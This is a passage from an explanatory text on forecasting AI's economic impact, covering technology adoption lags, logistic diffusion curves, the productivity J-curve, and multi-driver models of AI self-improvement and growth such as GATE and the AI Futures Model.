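A more serious problem is the assumption that labour is no longer needed at all. If AI could do nine-tenths of research but a person still had to run the experiments, those experiments would limit how fast research could proceed. Roodman adds that the time inventions take to spread and the limited supply of energy and materials would also hold growth below the hyperbola. A forecaster can test for the restored link by checking whether laboratories that buy more computing power make discoveries faster without hiring more people. If they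 do but the discoveries take years to reach factories and hospitals, economic growth will lag behind research.

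## Estimating how long adoption takes

A technology's *adoption lag* is the time between its first working use and its widespread use. A forecaster can date a capability correctly and still be decades wrong about when its effects arrive, because the lag is often long and harder to predict than the capability's date. Suppose someone expects an AI system that can do most of an accountant's work to arrive in 2030, give or take two years. If accounting firms then need between 5 and 30 years to adopt it and reorganise around it, the effects will arrive between 2033 and 2062. Knowing exactly when the system will arrive would narrow that 29-year range by only four years, because the other 25 come from uncertainty about the lag.

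### Why steam and electricity took so long

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. By 1830, British steam engines supplied 160,000 horsepower, no more than water power did, and made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam added to the yearly growth of British output per worker. It combines the effect of having more engines and railways per worker with the effect of both becoming more efficient.

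| Period | Stationary engines (percentage points a year) | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Crafts puts the lag after Watt's engine at about 80 years in this version and about 100 in the journal version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004). The two figures match the start and end of the period when steam's contribution peaked. Railways accounted for most of that peak. The contribution of stationary engines alone was largest after 1870, so the lag also depends on what a forecaster counts as steam technology.

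Much of the delay happened because the early steam engines weren't good enough. Watt's engine burned about 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century did with 5. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but only £8 in 1870. Until then, water power was cheaper for many factories. Most factories had good reason not to buy the engine Watt patented in 1769, so the cost of steam relative to water would have been a better guide to when they would adopt it than the date of the patent.

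Electric motors were useful much earlier in their history, and the delay in adopting them had more to do with the factories. Small workshops gained first because small steam engines were inefficient. Devine reports that they burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while large ones burned as little as 1.5. Printers and clothing makers also liked the motor's cleanliness and steady speed. Large factories had less reason to switch while their steam engines and shafts still worked.

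Engineers knew early on that they could do better than attach a motor to an old shaft. In 1891, the engineer H. C. Spaulding urged manufacturers to carry power around the factory by wire and to give each group of machines its own short shaft. Two years later, a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, received two proposals for large motors to turn its line shafts. General Electric instead proposed seventeen smaller motors, each driving a group of machines, and the owners chose this plan even though it cost the most.

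Few manufacturers followed quickly, and electric light spread slowly too. David notes that only 3 percent of US homes had it in 1899, and that it took roughly two more decades to reach half of them. In the 1920s, when firms finally built plants around the motor, output jumped both per hour worked and per unit of capital and labour combined. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, find that the combined measure had grown by less than 1 percent a year in manufacturing for about three decades, then grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than lucky inventions in a few industries. Some older plants kept their motor-driven line shafts until the 1960s.

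### How long technologies take to reach a country

Two histories are too few to establish a typical lag. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. This figure covers only the time until a technology first arrives in a country, so widespread use takes longer.

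Records often begin after a technology has arrived, so the researchers infer the arrival date from the shape of its growth. A simplified version of their curve is

$$y_t = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - \tau - D)$$

where $y_t$ is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use, or of what people produce with it, $\tau$ is the year of invention and $D$ is the arrival lag. The last term rises steeply just after arrival and then flattens. A sharp bend in the data therefore points to a recent arrival, and a nearly straight line to an old one.

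Adoption times vary widely around the average. In a draft of their paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) reported an average of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies explained 54 percent of the variance, and differences between countries explained 18 percent. A forecaster should therefore look for technologies that resemble the new one instead of using the average across all technologies.

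*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. Some of its estimates are below.

| Technology | Year of invention in the study | Average years until arrival in a country |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
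| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Arrival lags have shortened. In Fink and colleagues' data, the lag falls by about 1.1 percent for each year later a technology was invented, so it halves about every 62 years. Comin and Hobijn found in a draft that the acceleration ran through the whole two centuries, so it began long before digital technology. According to a summary of their work reposted by the Foresight Institute, the lag falls by 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented.

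There are several reasons not to extend that trend to AI. Fink and colleagues' data end in 2023, so a technology from 2009 could not show a lag of more than 14 years, and the average leaves out countries that had not yet adopted it. Their 4G figure counts people who live within range of a network, whether or not they use it. Their abstract gives a lag of 15 years for technologies from after 2000, but the only two such technologies in their table have lags of 7 and 2 years. The separate trend lines for rich and poor countries cross at about 1980, after which they imply that poor countries receive new technologies before rich ones, so neither line is likely to hold for recent inventions.

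The exceptions to the trend are more useful than the trend itself. Solar power and electric cars are recent, but they needed new factories, and their lags are about as long as those of electricity and the petrol car. Mobile networks and the internet could use a lot of existing equipment. AI that runs on office computers might spread like the internet, and AI that runs robots might spread like the electric car.

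When a technology arrives in a country is also a poor guide to how intensively it will be used there. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do, even after allowing for later arrival.

### The logistic adoption curve

For the spread of a technology *within* a country, forecasters usually fit the logistic curve. Zvi Griliches used it in 1957 to describe how farmers in the American Midwest took up hybrid corn. If $y$ is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology and $L$ is again the ceiling, the logistic formula rearranges to

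$$\ln\frac{y}{L-y} = k(t-t_0)$$

The left-hand side rises by $k$ every year, so two observations are enough to calculate $k$.

The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI. The share that did rose from 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026 on the same question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). With a ceiling of 100 percent and a gap of two-thirds of a year,

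$$k = \frac{\ln(0.22/0.78) - \ln(0.18/0.82)}{2/3} = \frac{-1.266 + 1.516}{0.667} \approx 0.38$$

At 90 percent adoption, the left-hand side of the logistic equation is $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197$. Reaching that level from July 2026 takes $(2.197 + 1.266)/0.376$, or about 9.2 years, which puts it in the autumn of 2035.

That date assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. If some never will, the same two observations give a different curve.

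| Ceiling, share of firms | Rate $k$ a year | Share using AI at the end of 2030 | Date of reaching 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.38 | 60% | 2035 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 56% | 2034 |
| 60% | 0.45 | 49% | 2032 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 38% | 2029 |

A lower ceiling on adoption makes adoption finish sooner, because the observed growth then covers more of the remaining distance. A forecast that reports only the date of near-complete adoption could therefore look optimistic even if it is pessimistic about the final level of adoption.

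One more observation could also move the date by years. If the survey's figure for November 2026 were 23 percent, the rate over the full year would be 0.31, and adoption would reach 90 percent in late 2037. A figure of 25 percent would bring that date forward to 2034. Rounding has a similar effect. The published 18 and 22 percent could be rounded from figures as close as 18.5 and 21.5 or as far apart as 17.5 and 22.5, which puts the 90 percent date between late 2033 and late 2038, before allowing for sampling error.

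Two points also can't show that the curve is logistic, because a straight line and an exponential fit them perfectly too. The straight line reaches 90 percent in late 2037, and the exponential reaches it in early 2031.

The electric motor provides a test of the two-point method. The table below gives the forecasts someone would have made by fitting a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent to Devine's figures for each pair of census years.

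| Years used | Forecast of motors' share ten years later | Actual share | Forecast date of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 and 1899 | 48% | 25% | 1917 |
| 1899 and 1909 | 68% | 53% | 1927 |
| 1909 and 1919 | 80% | 78% | 1936 |

Every forecast of the 90 percent date was too early, because motors had reached only 86 percent by 1939. The rate kept falling, from 0.29 a year in the 1890s to 0.12 in the 1910s. The method worked well over ten years once motors had passed halfway, but AI use among firms is well short of that. If AI's rate fell by a third, as the motor's did after 1909, 90 percent adoption would come in about 2040 instead of 2035.

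The horsepower share reflects both how many firms had motors and how much they used them. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic curve when the measure includes intensity of use. A forecaster can reasonably use the curve for the share of firms that have tried AI, but has less reason to use it for the share of work that AI does.

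Models differ in how they explain the spread of adoption. In *epidemic* models, firms learn about a technology from earlier users, so growth depends on the number of existing users. In *rank* models, firms differ in size, skills and costs, and each adopts when doing so becomes worthwhile. Both can produce an S-shaped curve. But if rank models are right, a fall in the price of AI or a jump in its reliability would change the rate $k$, so a forecaster should model price and reliability directly.

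### Why measured productivity can fall first

Firms that adopt a new technology often have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and clean up their data. Much of this work is an investment, but official statistics mostly don't count it as output. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how this makes measured productivity dip and then climb, like a letter J. While firms are investing, statisticians count the workers and machines in use but not everything they produce, so productivity looks too low. Later, the investment raises output, but statisticians don't count the capital it created, so productivity growth looks too high.

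Take a firm with 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's work around AI. The redesign raises everyone's output by 15 percent.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers on the redesign | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign at cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
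| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent, then rises by 28 percent in year 3. Firms across an economy start at different times, so the overall dip would probably look like several years of slow growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for unmeasured investment in computer hardware and software, the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16 percent higher than the official measure.

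The electric motor fits this pattern only loosely. In Devine's figures, output per unit of capital in US manufacturing fell by 18 percent between 1909 and 1919, then rose by 52 percent by 1929. But the ratio had been falling since 1879, before any factory had an electric motor, so something else must explain much of the decline.

The J-curve is also too easy to use as an excuse for flat productivity, which we'd see both if firms were building up valuable unmeasured capital and if the technology wasn't much use. To tell these apart, a forecaster needs separate evidence of the investment, such as hours spent on retraining, or evidence that the earliest adopters have started to outperform other firms.

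Software is a useful case because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A forecaster who used coding activity to predict the supply of new software would have greatly overestimated it.

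People still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it, and these steps may have become bottlenecks. Some of the extra code may also have been worth less than what programmers wrote before, which would help explain the downloads. If bottlenecks are holding back releases, they should catch up as firms reorganise or automate the remaining steps, but if the extra code is worth less, they may never catch up. The aggregate figures can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late might.

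### Whether AI will follow the old pattern

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case for long lags in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal", they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, whose enormous effects took decades to arrive. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, people's first use of those products, and the changes organisations make around them. Methods can improve very quickly without speeding up the later stages much.

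The argument for slow adoption is strongest for work in which mistakes can cause serious harm. A company can't learn how an AI system behaves in a hospital without using it in one, but patients could be harmed and regulators would step in if it did this recklessly. So developers have to extend its use gradually, as they have done with self-driving cars. Organisations also change slowly for reasons that have little to do with AI, including contracts, professional rules and managers who don't want to lose their departments.

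Narayanan and Kapoor also give little weight to large numbers of users. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. How much each firm uses AI can matter more than how many firms use it. If all firms are the same size, 22 percent of them use AI for a tenth of their work, and it saves 30 percent of the time on that work, the economy saves about 0.7 percent of its working time. Extending the same light use to 90 percent of firms would raise the saving to 2.7 percent, while having the original firms use AI for 60 percent of their work would raise it to about 4 percent.

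One argument for expecting faster adoption is that AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own, so it doesn't need new factories or wiring. Another is that AI could do much of the adapting itself. An AI agent might rewrite a company's software, train its staff and convert its records. If that happens, the historical record is a poor guide, because people did the reorganising in every case it contains, as when they redesigned factories around electric motors.

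The evidence from 2026 supports the first reply on how fast AI spreads. About 22 percent of US firms were using AI less than four years after ChatGPT's release, whereas electric motors took about 24 years after Sprague's 1885 model to reach a quarter of factory power. This comparison overstates AI's lead because the survey counts a firm as a user however little it uses AI, but the gap is too large for that to be the only explanation. Still, 22 percent is far from widespread use, and existing devices have clearly not removed every obstacle.

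There is less evidence that AI can do its own integration work. Sarma and colleagues used language models to write most of their own report in late 2025. The models invented some references and got some facts wrong, and people had to check every citation and carry drafts between the models. The researchers expect later systems to take over much of this coordination. In January 2026, more than a million AI agents joined Moltbook, a social network for them. Security researchers found that people were directing most of the activity, so agent counts, like user counts, can overstate a technology's independence.

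Demirer and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the faster view. Software companies have no line shafts to remove, their work is already digital, and their staff know how to use AI. If AI could remove the obstacles to its own adoption, we would expect this to happen first in software companies, but their output rose far less than activity. However, the study came out in the same month as GPT-6 Astra, so its data come from weaker systems. Better agents might review and test code as well as write it.

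For now, short lags make sense for the spread of AI that runs on existing computers, and much longer ones for its effects on output, especially where firms need new equipment or a regulator's permission. The output lags should shrink if software releases start to catch up with coding activity without companies employing more engineers. If the gap between releases and coding activity is still as wide after several more generations of AI models, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades will look better.

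## Modelling several drivers together

A forecast of AI's effect on the economy needs a path for capability, a path for adoption and an account of how they affect each other. A multi-driver model can provide all three, but it needs more assumptions than a trend line. Forecasters usually start by listing the drivers and writing an equation for how they combine. They then add feedback loops and *bottlenecks*, which are scarce inputs that limit total output even when other inputs are plentiful. Next comes *calibration*, which means setting the model's numbers from data where data exist. Finally, they vary each assumption to see how much the forecast changes.

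### The Kaya identity

The simplest multi-driver models just multiply. Yoichi Kaya, a Japanese energy economist, proposed a well-known one for carbon dioxide emissions around 1990:

$$F = P \times \frac{G}{P} \times \frac{E}{G} \times \frac{F}{E}$$

$F$ is emissions from energy, $P$ is population, $G$ is economic output and $E$ is energy use. The right-hand side cancels to $F$, so the equation is true by definition. Using it to predict emissions requires forecasts of the four factors.

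Because the factors multiply, their growth rates roughly add. The table's middle column shows the growth rates for the 2010s from the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions. The right-hand column shows the rates if population growth halved and energy became cleaner much faster.

| Factor | 2010s, % a year | Alternative, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Population | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Output per person | +2.3 | +2.3 |
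| Energy per unit of output | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Emissions per unit of energy | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| Total emissions | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Emissions after 30 years (start = 100) | about 140 | about 80 |

A trend line through total emissions gives the middle column. A forecaster who looks at each factor separately can use what they know about birth rates and solar panel prices, and may expect emissions to fall before the total shows any sign of it. But the factors also affect each other. Richer families tend to have fewer children, for example, so a forecaster who predicts higher output per person should probably predict lower population growth too.

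### When breaking a forecast into parts helps

Splitting a total into factors adds no information on its own. If a forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of each Kaya factor over the same years, extends the four lines and multiplies the results, the forecast is identical to one from a single line fitted to the logarithm of total emissions. The split helps only when the forecaster knows something about a factor beyond its past trend.

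Multiplying forecasts of several factors can make errors larger. Suppose there are four factors, and the forecast of each has a typical error of 10 percent. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the typical error in the product is about 20 percent. But when one optimistic person chooses every number, the forecasts are often all too high. If each is 10 percent too high, the product is 46 percent too high.

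Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong tested the method in 1994 by asking people to estimate quantities either directly or by estimating the parts and multiplying them. Splitting the problem improved the estimates when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but otherwise often made them worse. The effects of a transformative technology are usually extreme and uncertain, which favours splitting, but forecasters can rarely check their estimates of the parts.

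### Feedback loops

In the Kaya identity, emissions have no effect on the factors that produce them. AI may be different, because AI systems can do research that improves AI. Suppose they do all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. Let $A$ be the capability of the software, measured by how much research it gets out of each chip, and let $Q$ be all the research effort so far. If each doubling of $Q$ yields $r$ doublings of $A$, then in suitable units

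$$A = Q^r, \qquad \frac{dQ}{dt} = cA$$

The second equation closes the loop, since capability supplies the effort. The growth rate of capability is $r$ times the growth rate of $Q$:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{r}{Q}\frac{dQ}{dt} = rc\,\frac{A}{Q} = rc\,A^{1-1/r}$$

If $r$ is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as capability rises. If $r$ is below 1, the difficulty of finding good ideas rises faster than AI's ability to find them, and growth slows. Each doubling of capability takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. The table shows the result if the first doubling takes a year.

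| $r$ | Change in each doubling time | Length of the tenth doubling | Time to improve about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 1.0 | none | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 6.5 weeks | 4.4 years |

With $r = 1.5$, capability becomes infinite after 4.8 years. As with the doomsday equation, that can't happen, so the formula describes only the period before some limit slows the loop.

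### Estimates of *r*

*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given level. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that on a steady growth path, $r$ equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They collect published estimates of both rates. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. If staff get a weight of one-third and chips two-thirds, research effort has grown about threefold a year.

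The next table divides the logarithm of each estimate of efficiency growth by the logarithm of three.

| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency a year | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training, leading models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Initial training, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
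| All stages, a later estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The values fall on both sides of 1, so we can't tell from these data whether a fully automated loop would speed up or slow down. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden use a similar range, from 0.4 to 3.6, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

The input data are weak as well. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of the computing power behind models released since 2024 are uncertain, that headcounts include people who do no research, and that there are no data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for research. Chips and staff also grew quickly throughout the period, so if new algorithms help mainly when developers also train larger models, $r$ on a fixed stock of chips is lower than the table suggests.

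### Bottlenecks

The loop above has one input, but real research also needs experiments, and real production needs machines, buildings and people who work with their hands. Economists often combine two inputs with a formula based on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$:

$$Y = \left(wL^{-\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}} + (1-w)K^{-\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}}\right)^{-\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

$L$ is cognitive labour, $K$ is everything else and $w$ is the weight on cognitive labour. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents are $-1$:

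$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{2L} + \dfrac{1}{2K}}$$

One unit of each input gives one unit of output. If the other input stays fixed, doubling cognitive labour raises output to 1.33, ten times as much raises it to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. As $L$ grows without limit, its term approaches zero and output approaches 2, only double the starting level.

For any elasticity below 1, the ceiling is $(1-w)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$ times the starting output, and it is very sensitive to $\sigma$.

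| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if cognitive labour has half the weight | Ceiling if it has nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 1 billion times |

At an elasticity of 0.9, the ceiling is too high to matter for most forecasts. It is hard to estimate $\sigma$ well enough to choose a row. For AI research, Cunningham and colleagues cite only one attempt to measure how well labour can replace computing power for experiments, and they report that it was inconclusive.

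A bottleneck can stop a feedback loop that was strong at the start. In the example with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, 1 percent more cognitive labour initially raises research effort by 0.5 percent. After cognitive labour has grown tenfold, another 1 percent raises effort by only 0.09 percent. The loop therefore needs an $r$ above 2 to speed up at the start, and an $r$ above 11 after the tenfold increase.

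This calculation holds $K$ fixed. In AI research, $K$ is largely computing power. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* notes that the total stock of computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If computing power for experiments keeps growing at that pace, the ceiling doubles every seven months too. A forecaster who uses a bottleneck to argue for slow progress therefore has to forecast the supply of chips, electricity and money.

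### The strength of the loop in 2026

Companies have not yet automated all AI research, so $r$ alone doesn't settle whether progress will speed up. Cunningham and colleagues define *self-sustaining acceleration* as growth that speeds up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. It requires

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1 percent, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. In the simple loop with full automation, both equal 1. A bottleneck lowers $\varepsilon_{R,C}$.

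Using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability, they calculate that the condition holds if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate the gain since the launch of coding agents at 9 percent per point, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining. They also find that the gain has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

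The 9 percent comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. At Epoch's pace of about 15 points a year, it implies that research productivity would rise about 3.6-fold in a year. Demirer and colleagues found a much smaller increase in software releases, about 30 percent. If AI research had gained only that much over 15 points, the gain would be less than 2 percent per point. The comparison is imperfect because software firms and AI laboratories do different work, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on self-reported speed. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists call the calibration "very loose" and say the least certain link is from better models to faster algorithmic progress.

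Even if the loop passes the threshold, the acceleration may be temporary. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before. AI is likely to help most with work it can check easily, such as making existing software run faster. But a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

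An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can measure success, without improving as quickly at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. Epoch's index might then rise quickly while economic output hardly changed.

The loop in which AI companies spend revenue on more computing power and data is slower, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that it is already running. If AI raised revenue enough, this loop could speed up progress even if algorithms did not improve.

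### From computing power to economic output

Earlier multi-driver models of AI started with computing power. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report used the human brain to estimate the computing power needed to train a transformative AI system. It then forecast when developers could afford that much, allowing for better algorithms, and reached a median date of 2050. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model added a feedback loop in which AI gradually automates the tasks that make up AI research. With his settings, it gave a date of 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the write-up of a later model, reports that with updated inputs, Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

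Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects this approach to a model of the whole economy. Its name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and it has three parts:

1. The AI development module turns investment in chips, data centres and research into *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better hardware and algorithms.
2. The automation module turns effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. Developers have to divide effective compute between training better systems and running more copies of existing ones.
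3. The macroeconomic module combines human labour, AI labour and capital to produce output. The economy consumes part of this and invests the rest, including in more AI.

Faster automation raises output, which pays for more computing power and so for more automation. Several bottlenecks slow this loop. Tasks that AI can't yet do hold back total output, building factories and data centres faster costs more, and energy limits how much computing is possible. Users can also add a fixed resource, such as land.

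With its median settings, GATE gives a date of 2034 for AGI. In the model, a *social planner*, an imaginary decision-maker, chooses investment to give people the most valuable consumption over time. In the standard version, the planner knows how much automation each investment will buy. Real investors don't know this, and Epoch expects that adding their uncertainty would slow both investment and automation, which is one reason to treat 2034 as an early date. GATE also leaves out limits on training data, assumes a fixed list of work tasks and ignores technological progress outside AI, and these simplifications could push the date either way. The model is most useful for comparing two sets of assumptions in the same economy.

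### The AI Futures Model

Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues built the AI Futures Model to forecast the automation of AI research directly. It uses METR's time horizon instead of the comparison with the brain, and has three stages.

1. *Automating coding.* The model extends METR's trend until AI could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's contribution to research, and for the possibility that each doubling takes less time than the last.
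2. *Automating research taste.* *Taste* means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher.
3. *Self-improvement.* AI does all the research, and the model estimates how long it takes to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Experiments need computing power, so faster coding helps less and less once programmers are no longer the bottleneck. After that, progress depends mainly on whether AI gets better at choosing experiments faster than good ideas run out.

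With Lifland's settings, the model's median date for automated coding was late 2030. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for model errors and data shortages, with the middle 80 percent of outcomes falling between mid-2027 and 2085. In his median case, if taste were the only thing improving after full automation, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.8 in the simple loop above. But the doublings got faster in 38 percent of his simulations, and the model's estimated chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year was 26 percent.

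These percentages describe Lifland's uncertainty about the settings. Data support only some of the settings, and the write-up calls the rest intuitive guesses.

### How much the curve's shape decides

The group's earlier model was the basis for the timeline in *AI 2027*, a fictional account of rapid AI progress. It gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a physicist who writes as titotal objected that this choice largely fixed the answer. If the first doubling takes $D$ months, then $n$ doublings take

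$$10D\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

so the horizon becomes infinite after $10D$ months, whatever its starting value. The table uses a first doubling of five months.

| Increase in horizon needed | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000-fold | 50 months | 33 months |
| About 33,000-fold | 75 months | 40 months |
| About 1 million-fold | 100 months | 44 months |
| Unlimited | never | 50 months |

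Two forecasters might disagree by a factor of a thousand about how long a task AI must manage before it can replace programmers. If the length of task AI can manage doubles at a constant rate, that disagreement moves the forecast date by more than four years. If each doubling takes less time than the last, it moves the date by only 11 months, so evidence about what current models can do has little effect on the forecast.

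Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues defend the curve by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. The time horizon would then be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity. This is a reasonable argument about where the curve ends, but we can't infer from it when the doubling times start to shrink or by how much.

Factors other than the shape of the curve also contributed to the early dates. With median settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a "superhuman coder" if each doubling took less time than the last, and September 2028 if every doubling took the same time. The new model also uses shrinking doubling times, but gives December 2031. The *AI Futures Model* write-up breaks down the five-year difference between January 2027 and December 2031.

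| Change from the old model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 years later |
| Updated settings, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year later |
| Slower growth in chips and staff | 1 year later |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year later |

The first row includes two mistakes in the old model. It didn't properly account for diminishing returns to research, so permanently doubling research speed permanently doubled progress. It also had a programming error that exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. These four changes moved the date three times as far as switching to equal doublings in the old model would have, though titotal was right about how the curve works.

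The shape still matters a great deal in the new model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that one setting, which controls how quickly doubling times shrink, can move the forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. It suggests directly estimating how much AI speeds up research, because the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine that setting. The note's simpler model forecasts nearly full automation of AI research in about 2032.

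Kokotajlo checked his own forecast in a similar way. Switching to equal doublings delayed his date for automated coding by five years, to 2034, but a doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he, Lifland and Halstead put the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. This supports the faster pace but doesn't show that doubling times will keep shrinking. Kokotajlo, too, had suggested that the recent speed-up came from the growth of reinforcement learning, which would make it temporary.

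### From automated tasks to GDP

The models above mostly forecast what AI can do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, takes AI capability as given and calculates its effect on the US economy by 2030. It separates cognitive workers, who include managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, from all other workers. In the model, AI affects only the cognitive group, which has about 62 percent of jobs.

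To a first approximation, three assumptions determine the productivity gain:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx 0.6 \times m \times d \times a$$

Here 0.6 is labour's share of income, $m$ is the share of the economy's work tasks that AI can affect, $d$ is how much of that work people do with AI, and $a$ is the logarithm of the productivity gain on it. These assumptions are multiplied together, as the Kaya factors are. The model then calculates how much capital firms add, how wages change and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs.

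| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect, $m$ | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI, $d$ | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain on that work, $a$ | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| AI work with no person involved | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to early 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
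| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Each of the first three assumptions is only 2.5 to 3 times as large in the extreme case as in the modest one. Together they make the productivity term and the effect on GDP about 20 times as large.

In the extreme case, GDP is a third larger than without AI, but total labour income is hardly higher because owners of capital receive almost all of the gain. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower, while wages in other jobs are about 34 percent higher because workers in those jobs have become relatively scarce.

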